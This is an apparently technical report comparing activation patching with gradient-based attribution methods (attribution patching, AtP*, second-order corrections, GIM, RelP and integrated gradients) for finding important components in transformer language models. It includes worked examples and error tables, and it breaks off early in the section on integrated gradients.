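# Integrated gradients and Shapley values as measures of component importance in neural networks, compared with causal intervention

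## Components, positions and the effect of an intervention

A trained neural network has thousands to billions of parts, and most of them contribute little to any one behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, look for the parts that matter in two ways. One is intervention, which means changing a part, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. The other is attribution, which means dividing the output among all the parts by a formula. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are two well-known attribution measures. Integrated gradients adds up derivatives of the output along a path between two states of the network. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a part's contribution over all possible orders of switching the parts on. Researchers usually judge attribution scores against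 interventions, so this section begins with the effect of an intervention.

### A transformer as a graph

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector for each token position through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one number per token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

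Because outputs add up, the whole computation is easy to draw as a graph. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) take heads and MLPs as nodes and draw an edge from each node to every later one, so that a node's input is the sum of all earlier outputs. Their graph of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 heads and 12 MLPs, has 32,491 edges, counting each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations.

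In this report, a component is any part of the network whose output we can read and replace, such as a head, a neuron, a whole layer or a learned feature. Its output is called its activation, which is a single number for a neuron and a vector for a head. A component has a separate activation at each token position, so *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a node as a token position paired with a site in the network. A 10-token prompt has ten times as many nodes as the network has sites.

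Integrated gradients and some other attribution measures are built from gradients, while Shapley values need only the model's output, computed with different sets of parts switched on. Let M be a number computed from the model's output and a the activation of one node. The gradient of M with respect to a is the list of partial derivatives ∂M/∂a₁, ∂M/∂a₂ and so on. Each is the rate at which M changes when that coordinate of a changes slightly and later computations adjust accordingly. The network's weights stay fixed (training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights instead). One backward pass gives the gradients for all activations. A gradient describes the effect of small changes around the current activation and may not predict the effect of large ones.

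### Patching one component

Activation patching is the standard intervention. Kramár and colleagues ran it on Pythia, a family of open language models, with a pair of very short prompts. The clean prompt gives "City: Barcelona" and, on the next line, "Country:", and the right continuation is "Spain". The reference prompt has Beijing for Barcelona and continues with "China". Every place name is a single token, so the two prompts line up position by position and differ at exactly one. The procedure has four steps:

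1. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt (the clean run) and compute the metric M, for instance the logit of "Spain" minus the logit of "China".
2. Run it on the Beijing prompt (the reference run) and store the activations.
3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but at the chosen node n overwrite the activation with the stored one from the Beijing run. All later components recompute their outputs from the altered value.
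4. Subtract the clean metric from the patched one.

In symbols, the effect of the intervention is

I(n) = M(clean, with n ← its reference value) − M(clean).

As an invented example, suppose M is +6 in the clean run and −5 in the reference run, and patching one head at the final position brings it to +2. Then I(n) = 2 − 6 = −4. When the metric is a logit difference, a negative effect means the component supported "Spain", and a positive effect means it worked against "Spain". Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the right answer, so their signs are reversed. They rank nodes by the absolute value of I(n), averaged over prompt pairs when they have several. Averaging gives a small score to a neuron that matters for only one name in a large set.

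The two runs are identical at the positions before the city name, because this kind of language model computes each position only from the tokens up to it. Patching there replaces an activation with itself, so I(n) is exactly zero. A component at the city's position can't directly affect the prediction, which is computed at the last position, but its I(n) can still be large because later heads carry its output forward. I(n) measures the total effect of the patch, including the changes it causes in later components.

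The measured effect of an intervention depends heavily on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the difference between the logits of the correct and wrong answers, because components add to the residual stream and the logits are close to linear in it. A component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability of that token by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is coarser still, since it doesn't change until the top answer does. The logit difference also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

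The choice of output measure can change which components a study finds. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the heads of GPT-2 small on sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere, John gives something away, and the model must name Mary as the recipient. Earlier work had identified two heads that reduce the model's preference for the correct name. When the corrupted prompt swapped one name for another, patching identified both heads if the effect was measured by logit difference, but only one if it was measured by probability.

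### Noising, denoising and ablation

The procedure above writes a reference value into the clean run. This is noising, and it tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising goes the other way. It writes a clean value into the reference run and tests whether that value is sufficient to bring the behaviour back:

D(n) = M(reference, with n ← its clean value) − M(reference).

Researchers often divide D(n) by the gap between the clean and reference values of the metric, so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. If patching a head in the Beijing run raises M from −5 to −1, the normalised effect is 4/11, or about 0.36.

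If the metric were a linear function of all the activations, D(n) would equal −I(n) and the direction of patching would not matter. Real networks are not linear, and Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show why this matters. Let components A and B each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run. If the output is 1 only when both are 1 (an AND gate), noising A changes the output by −1, while denoising A alone has no effect. If either one is enough (an OR gate), noising A has no effect because B still works, while denoising A fully restores the output. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss both A and B in one of the two circuits. Denoising can also miss early components, because a late component's activation already depends on the components before it, and restoring that activation can restore the behaviour without revealing which earlier components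 produced it.

Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value, either zero or the component's mean over a dataset, rather than with the activation from a matched prompt. It removes everything the component contributes, relevant or not, while patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. In the Barcelona example, both prompts share a small form layout with a "City" line and a "Country" line. Patching from the Beijing prompt leaves a component that recognises this layout undisturbed, so its measured effect is near zero, but ablating the same component could ruin the prediction.

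Zero is often considered a poor replacement value. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers it unprincipled in general, except for units whose resting value is zero, such as sparse autoencoder features (directions that an auxiliary network learns to decompose a layer's activations). *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting prompt exists.

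### Why anyone wants a substitute

Patching requires a separate forward pass for each node. This is practical for whole layers on a short prompt, and even for all the heads of a large model, but impractical for neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At a hundred forward passes a second, patching them all for a single prompt pair would take about 310 days. A gradient-based method can estimate the effects of all the nodes with a total of two forward passes and one backward pass.

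An estimate can also help researchers choose which nodes to patch. Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by estimated effect, which takes little compute, and then patch the highest-ranked ones to measure their actual effects. This reveals false positives, but it misses any important node with a low estimate (a false negative) unless someone also patches the remaining nodes.

This argument applies to gradients but much less to Shapley values. Computing an exact Shapley value generally requires the metric for every subset of components, which takes far more runs than intervening on one component at a time. People compute Shapley values because these values count what components do in combination.

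### Comparing two rankings

Suppose someone has both lists for the same model, the patching effects xᵢ and the attribution scores yᵢ. Four statistics are in common use.

- Pearson correlation, r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²], measures how closely the points lie to a straight line.
- Spearman correlation, ρ, is the same formula applied to ranks in place of values.
- Kendall correlation, τ, goes through all pairs of components and subtracts the share that the two lists order oppositely from the share that they order alike.
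- Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest components in one list that are also among the k highest in the other.

A gradient estimate can pick out the most important attention heads and still rank the full set differently from patching. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared a gradient estimate with full patching, head by head, in Llama-3.1-70B, which has 5,120 heads. The Pearson correlation was 0.983 and the Spearman correlation was 0.60. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, the top 50 by 90% and the top 150 by 91%. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues warn that the complete rankings are not interchangeable.

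The likely reason is that most heads have almost no effect. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of circuits in image-generating diffusion models, found the same gap (median Pearson 0.76, median Spearman 0.56 for features on the text side) and attributed it to a tight cluster of strong influences plus a wide scatter of weak ones whose order is mostly noise. This noise can dominate a rank correlation. If 20 of 5,120 heads matter and the other 5,100 have effects near zero, 99.2% of the 13.1 million pairs that enter Kendall's τ lie wholly among the 5,100. An estimate that ranked the 20 perfectly, placed them above all the others and ordered the rest at random would have a τ of about 0.01.

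Near-zero components can also make an estimate look more accurate than it is. In the Barcelona prompt, three of the seven input positions come before the city name. Every patching effect at those positions is exactly zero, as is any score that multiplies by the change in activation. If all nodes are ranked by absolute value, the nodes at those positions tie for last in both the patching effects and the scores. Even if the two rankings were unrelated at the other four positions, the Spearman correlation over all nodes would be about 0.80.

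Pearson correlation fails in another way, because a single large value can dominate it. For example, suppose two lists give effects for the same 100 components. One component has an effect of 10 in both lists, and the other 99 have unrelated effects with a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected r is around 0.92, even though the lists agree on only one component.

Top-k overlap avoids most of this and is probably the most useful of the four for someone who plans to patch the leading candidates anyway, but it counts all misses equally. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, report that a gradient estimate recovered 95% of the top 20 heads in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary task. Yet one head ranked 7th by patching and 27th by the estimate, which put its effect at less than a quarter of the true size.

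When size matters as well as order, mean absolute error is the better measure, but it also averages over very uneven errors. In a GPT-2 example in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### Accuracy and identity

When an attribution score and an intervention disagree, there are two possible explanations, and they call for different responses.

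The score may be a poor estimate of the intervention's effect. This can be tested by comparing the two one node at a time, with the same prompts, replacement values and metric. Any difference is then approximation error, which a better approximation can reduce. The size of this error varies a great deal between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied the same gradient estimate to two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The Pearson correlation between the estimate and the patching results was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5.

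Alternatively, the score may measure something else. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads by the estimated effect of writing a clean average activation into a corrupted prompt, one head at a time, and then tested the ranking by setting growing groups of heads to zero on clean prompts. As they point out, these are different interventions, and a perfect estimate of one could still predict the other badly. In the toy circuits, the Shapley value and the noising effect differ even when both are computed exactly. The Shapley value of A is one half in both the AND and OR circuits, but its noising effect has size 1 in the AND circuit and 0 in the OR circuit.

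## Gradient times activation change: a first-order estimate of a patch

Attribution patching estimates the results of activation patching without running the patches. It treats the metric as a linear function of each activation, takes the slope from a gradient, and multiplies it by the change the patch would make to that activation. Nanda proposed the method as an exploratory technique in *Attribution Patching*.

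### From a patch to a gradient

Take one node n, with activation a in the clean run and a′ in the reference run, and let δ = a′ − a be the change that a noising patch makes. If the prompt stays fixed and later components recompute their outputs, the metric is a function of this one activation, M(a). A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms.

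The left side is I(n), the effect of the patch. On the right, ∇M(a) is the gradient, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

Î(n) = ∇M(a)·δ = Σₖ (∂M/∂aₖ)(a′ₖ − aₖ).

Suppose a head's output has two coordinates, (2, −1) in the Barcelona run and (0, 1) in the Beijing run, and the gradient is (1.5, −0.2). Then δ = (−2, 2) and the estimate is −3 − 0.4 = −3.4. If the real patch lowers the metric from 6 to 2, the true effect is −4, so the estimate is 15% too small in magnitude.

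Estimating the effect of patching every node takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward pass on the reference prompt stores every a′, and the forward pass on the clean prompt stores every a and computes M. The backward pass then applies the chain rule from M back through each layer to get the gradient at every node. One backward pass is enough because every noising patch starts from the same clean run. Denoising patches start from the reference run, so the backward pass has to run there instead. Nanda estimates that this method is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model.

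The estimate is exact whenever M is linear in that node's activation with everything else held fixed, even if M isn't linear in all the activations together. For example, the AND gate of the previous section can be written as M = AB and the OR gate as M = A + B − AB, with A = B = 1 in the clean run and 0 in the reference run. In the AND gate, ∂M/∂A = B = 1, so the estimate for A is −1, which is the true noising effect. In the OR gate, ∂M/∂A = 1 − B = 0, so the estimate is 0, which is also correct. By symmetry, the same holds for B, so attribution patching misses both components of the OR gate only because noising does.

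Gradient scores are also additive, unlike the effects of real patches. The score of an MLP layer is the sum of its neurons' scores, and the score of a head over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position. In the OR gate, A and B together therefore get 0 + 0 = 0, although patching both at once changes the output by −1. Scores from different layers shouldn't be added, because the score of a head in layer 7 already includes its effect through layer 8.

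### Scoring edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy extend the estimate to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023). Patching the edge from n₁ to n₂ means giving n₂ the input it would have if n₁ had its reference output, while every other component still reads the clean output of n₁. The estimate is

Î(n₁ → n₂) = Δr(n₁) · ∂M/∂r(n₂),

where Δr(n₁) is the change in what n₁ adds to the residual stream and ∂M/∂r(n₂) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of n₂. The first factor depends only on the source and the second only on the target. Three passes give both factors for all nodes, and each edge then costs one dot product. By the chain rule, the scores of all edges that leave a node, including its direct edge to the output, sum to the node's own score.

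Edge attribution patching sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as a proposed circuit. Zhang and Wang timed the scoring step at 1.6 seconds for the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small over 100 examples. But the number of dot products grows with the square of the number of nodes. Kramár and colleagues calculate that in Pythia 2.8B these products take more compute than the two factors, even when each MLP layer is a single node, and that the gap is much wider when every neuron is a node.

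### Where a straight line fails

The simplest failure occurs when the curve flattens out. Let M(x) = 1 − (1 − x)², with x = 1 in the clean run and a baseline of 0. Replacing x with 0 lowers M from 1 to 0, an effect of −1. The derivative, 2(1 − x), is 0 at x = 1, so attribution patching gives this component a score of 0. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × (−1)² = −1. This is the entire effect that the first-order estimate misses, since M is quadratic and has no higher-order terms. In the denoising direction, from x = 0 to x = 1, the initial slope is 2, so the estimate is 2, twice the true effect.

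Some metrics can make the first-order estimate zero for every component. Some researchers measure the effect of ablations by the KL divergence between the output distributions of the altered and unaltered models. This divergence is never negative and is 0 when nothing has changed, so it is at its minimum for the unaltered model, where all its gradients are zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* avoids the problem by using metrics specific to each task.

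With an ordinary metric, the estimate's accuracy depends mostly on how much of the network the patch replaces. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimate closely matched real patches for head outputs, the vectors inside heads and most whole-layer outputs, but matched them poorly for the full residual stream and the first MLP layer. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer, and this step is far from linear when a patch replaces the whole vector. Nanda suspects that the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embedding, which has a separate value for each word, so a straight line between two words' values has little meaning.

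Zhang and Wang found a median relative error of 4% to 7% for attention heads in four models, but 42% to 45% for the residual stream in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. For neurons, the error depended on where they read the activation. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for the input to the activation function and 4% for its output. Kramár and colleagues point out that this choice doesn't change the real patch, only whether the gradient also has to approximate the activation function. The estimates were best for sparse autoencoder features. At two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimates for about 2,500 features per layer correlated with the patching effects at above 0.999.

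### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues identify two common causes of false negatives, the important nodes that receive low estimates.

The first cause is saturated attention. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The dot product of query and key gives each position a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. If a patch changes a single key, the weight on that position is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends.

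Suppose this curve gives a weight of 0.999 at a score of 7 in the clean run, and the reference key would lower the score to −1. The slope at 7 is about 0.0009, so the gradient estimate of the drop in weight is 0.007. The actual drop, from 0.999 to 0.27, is 0.73, a hundred times larger.

The repair is to compute the softmax step exactly and use the gradient only for what follows. For a query, the method combines the reference query with the clean keys, works out the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to the weights:

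Î(query) = (new weights − clean weights) · ∂M/∂weights.

The same calculation must be repeated for each key and each later query that attends to it. A direct implementation would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key preserves the ratios between the other positions' attention weights, and using this fact makes the time proportional to the square of the prompt length. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

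The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. A 10% error would matter little if the component had only one of these effects, but here it leaves the component ranked far too low.

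Kramár and colleagues' fix for this, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. It then sums the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because dropping the component's own layer gives an estimate of 0. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Dropping that layer gives 10, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.1. The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. This matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the score no longer depends on a near-perfect cancellation.

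The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that cancellation causes the false negatives. Among the neurons of Pythia-12B on the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop recovered three large false negatives. Two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would predict. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs.

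### How many patches it takes to find the important nodes

To test these methods, Kramár and colleagues measured the "cost of verified recall", the number of forward passes, including those used for the estimate, needed to patch all K nodes with the largest true effects when working down the ranked list. With a perfect ranking, this takes K passes. If nine of the ten most important nodes are among the first 20 in the list and the tenth is in place 3,000, finding nine takes about 20 passes and finding all ten takes about 3,000.

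They ran the test on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the Barcelona pair, a sentence pair of the John-and-Mary type, two unrelated snippets of text, and two larger sets of prompt pairs. Attribution patching beat every alternative that uses only real patches, such as patching nodes in random order, patching them in blocks, or patching random subsets and comparing the averages. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated snippets, so its success doesn't seem to depend on a carefully matched pair.

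Recomputing the softmax helped most with queries and keys. GradDrop helped on single prompt pairs but helped less across many, because cancellation tends to be specific to a prompt and averages out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair. For a set of prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and attribution patching with only the recomputed softmax for attention nodes.

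Any ranking may place important nodes low on the list. To check for this, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the remaining nodes. For each node, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't, then use a statistical test to put an upper bound on the largest effect the ranking missed.

AtP* did notably worse in the denoising direction on the John-and-Mary task, and Kramár and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. They also tested only the order of the estimates, not whether their sizes are right.

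### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang studied the sizes. They split the error of the estimate into two parts,

I(n) − Î(n) = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ,

where Φ collects the higher-order terms. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the line from a to a′, then |Φ| ≤ L₃‖δ‖³/6. For small patches the quadratic term should therefore dominate.

That term depends on the whole network downstream of the patch. A correction for a neuron that used only f″, the curvature of its own activation function, would take less compute, but Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times larger than f″ and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). This correction produced errors above 750%.

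The network-level term can be computed from the vector Hδ, without the full matrix H. To get Hδ, one takes the dot product of the gradient with δ and differentiates the result. This Hessian-vector product adds one backward pass. If the patch is too large for a single quadratic step, a multi-step version divides the path from a to a′ into K equal pieces and applies the first- and second-order terms on each. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks by a factor of K².

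Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real patches of attention heads in five model families. They measured error as the mean absolute error on the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The tasks are the John-and-Mary task (names), completing a year so that a war ends after it began (years), and factual completion (facts). The last column shows results for GIM, a method that modifies the backward pass.

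| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 39.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 24.8% |
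| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | 71.4% |

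The correction works well on the name task, except in Pythia-410M, where a single step overshoots and doubles the error. It does little for factual completion. The median error across all heads does fall by 72% to 90%, but the median head's estimate was already within a few per cent. Researchers most want accurate estimates for the five largest heads, and on the factual task those estimates remain off by a third to two thirds of the range.

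Some of this remaining error probably doesn't come from curvature. When only one head moves, integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the path, must converge to the patching effect as the number of steps grows. But on the name task in Pythia-410M, their error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. A small mismatch between how the estimates and the real patches were computed would produce such a plateau.

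### Flagging bad estimates

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as its size relative to the estimate,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Î(n)|),

so that a score near 1 means the omitted term is as large as the estimate itself. (The name is a little misleading, since a high score marks an unreliable estimate.) On 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The score worked much better once they set aside the quarter of components with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

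Zhang and Wang recommend scoring all components with little compute, flagging the suspicious ones and applying the correction only to those. But R contains the same quadratic term as the correction, so computing R for a component already gives its one-step correction. Flagging saves work only if the next step takes more compute, such as the multi-step version or a real patch.

Zhang and Wang say that the method scales to large models because one Hessian-vector product over all components yields every component's correction. For component i, this product gives a correction of ½ δᵢ · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes the interactions of i with every other component, while patching i alone involves only the term with j = i. In the AND gate, the first-order estimate for A is exact, at −1, and the batched correction would move it to −0.5. This has the same magnitude as A's Shapley value, so the corrected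 score no longer measures the effect of patching A alone.

In real models these interactions are large. Zhang and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B on the name task, with all 1,152 heads in the calculation, the combined interaction terms (the square root of their summed squares) for the median head were 77 times the head's own curvature term. Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each component avoids the problem, but in their measurements one such product took as long as about 15 real patches run in batches, so it is better to patch the component.

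### Rankings and the case of L4H11

The second-order correction improved the estimated effect sizes but hardly changed the overall ranking of heads. Zhang and Wang report Kendall correlations between attribution patching and real patching that range from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on names to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on facts, and the correction changed these by at most 0.015. The many heads with near-zero effects probably dominate this statistic too. The model with the best correlation had errors of 52% on its five most important heads, so a good ranking is not evidence that the estimated sizes are accurate.

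The correction mattered for individual heads near the cut-off. Patching ranked GPT-2's L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4) 7th, while attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its true effect was 0.765, but its estimate was 0.174. The second-order term added 0.230, which raised the estimate to 0.404 and moved the head to 12th place. The corrected estimate was still only about half of the true effect. The reliability score was 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above the threshold. With the correction, the top 20 heads were the same 20 that patching found.

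### Correcting estimates with a few real patches

An October 2026 follow-up by Zhang and colleagues uses real patches to learn about the errors in these estimates. Each real patch gives the error in the estimate for one component, and if the errors of different components are similar, one measurement can improve many estimates.

On a single prompt, their method patches 256 neurons in a layer. It draws 64 of them evenly from the whole ranking, and the other 192 are the remaining neurons with the largest estimates. It adds the median error of the 64 to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't patch. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this lowered the mean absolute error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates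 instead, the error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

The estimates were already good before any correction, with a summed error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the summed effects. The method reduced this to between 0.7% and 1.2%. It adds the same number to all the unpatched estimates, which can't change their order (except where a sign flips and one ranks by absolute value), and both approaches found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The method is useful for getting accurate sizes for thousands of small components, but patching the largest estimates works as well for finding the top few.

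When there are many prompts to analyze, the method learns a separate correction for each attention head from 1,600 real patches on 50 calibration prompts. On factual completion in two models, this cut the error of the heads' average effects by 75% to 79% without any patches on the new prompts. On the name task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had chosen calibration patches with large estimated effects, and they think the errors in those estimates were probably not typical. Where the correction helped, it had to be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the calibration required.

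### Changing the backward pass

Another group of methods takes the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes how the backward pass handles nonlinear steps. The simplest change is to treat the divisor in the model's normalisation step as a constant. Suppose that step divides a vector by its length, and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). The true output is then (0, 1), which a constant divisor predicts correctly, while the ordinary gradient predicts (1, 1). If the patch instead replaces (1, 0) with (1.1, 0), the true output remains (1, 0). The ordinary gradient predicts this correctly, but a constant divisor predicts (1.1, 0). Kramár and colleagues conclude that treating the divisor as constant should help when a patch turns the residual stream in a very different direction and will usually hurt when the patch is small.

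RelP, or relevance patching (2025), replaces gradients with what Zhang and colleagues call propagation coefficients. A simple example is a unit's output divided by its input. For M(x) = 1 − (1 − x)², this ratio is 1 at x = 1. Multiplying it by the change of −1 gives the true effect of −1, whereas the gradient gave 0. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, so the estimate is exact when the replacement value is 0. When the replacement value is 0.5, the estimate is −0.5 but the true effect is −0.25. Such a coefficient can therefore give a saturated component a nonzero score without estimating its patching effect accurately.

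GIM changes the backward pass through the attention softmax. A head's output is a weighted average o = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information it reads from position j and wⱼ is the attention weight. The derivative of o with respect to the score of position i is wᵢ(vᵢ − o). The −wᵢo term arises because the weights must sum to 1, so attention that leaves one position moves to the others. If two positions hold the same information and each has a weight of 0.5, then vᵢ = o and the derivative is zero, because lowering one score only moves attention to the other copy. The GIM paper describes this self-repair as a source of systematic underestimation. GIM removes its contribution from the gradient, so both positions get a substantial importance score.

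On the five most important heads, GIM had a larger error than plain attribution patching in 12 of the 13 comparisons in the table above. Zhang and Wang explain that GIM is designed for edge-level faithfulness, which means finding circuits that preserve the behaviour when everything outside them is replaced. The example with two copies shows why this goal conflicts with estimating the effects of single patches. Patching one copy has no effect, as the ordinary gradient correctly indicates. Replacing both copies at once, as a circuit test might, destroys the information, and GIM's scores are then the better guide. GIM's lower accuracy on single patches therefore does not show that it fails at its own task.

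GIM also did worse at identifying the top heads for single patches. For factual completion in Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap with the true top five fell from 46% to 24%. But in a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found that GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. That comparison seems to cover all heads, so GIM may improve the estimate for a typical head but distort the estimates for heads with the largest effects.

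## Integrated gradients, from inputs to internal components

Attribution patching uses the slope of the metric at a single point, the clean run, so it gives a low score to a component whose curve has flattened out there. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from the baseline to the clean value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the word vectors of a sentence. Other researchers later applied it to heads, neurons and edges. Applying it to a head requires deciding what else changes along the path, because a head's activation depends on every layer before it, whereas one pixel can change while the others stay fixed.

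### Definition and completeness

Let M be the metric as a function of the inputs x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and let x′ be the baseline, for example an all-black image. The point x′ + α(x − x′) lies a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the actual input. The integrated gradient of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

All the inputs move together along the straight line. The integral is the average slope in direction i along that line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i moves.

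The scores add up to the total change in the metric. To see why, write g(α) = M(x′ + α(x − x′)), which depends on α alone. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂M(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0), and the right side is the sum of the scores:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = M(x) − M(x′).

This property is called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that M be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which covers networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so it is differentiable everywhere except at 0.

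If only one input differs from the baseline, completeness attributes the whole change in output to that input. The gradient at a single point can fail to do this. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope at the input is 0, so multiplying it by the change in x gives 0. Integrated gradients instead uses the average slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is ½ because the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

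These scores are for the change from the baseline to the clean value, whereas I(n) is for the change from the clean value to the replacement. A score of +4 therefore corresponds to a noising effect of −4.

The straight line is only one possible path. For any smooth path γ from x′ to x, the score

∫₀¹ ∂M(γ(α))/∂γᵢ · (dγᵢ/dα) dα

is also complete, by the same derivation. But the path determines how the total is divided. In the AND gate M = AB, moving A and B together from 0 to 1 gives each a score of ∫₀¹ α dα = ½. If A moves first, it moves while B is still 0 and scores 0, and B then scores 1. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point to later counterexamples to the original uniqueness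 claims.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

In practice, one computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points and takes the average:

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Each point takes one forward and one backward pass.

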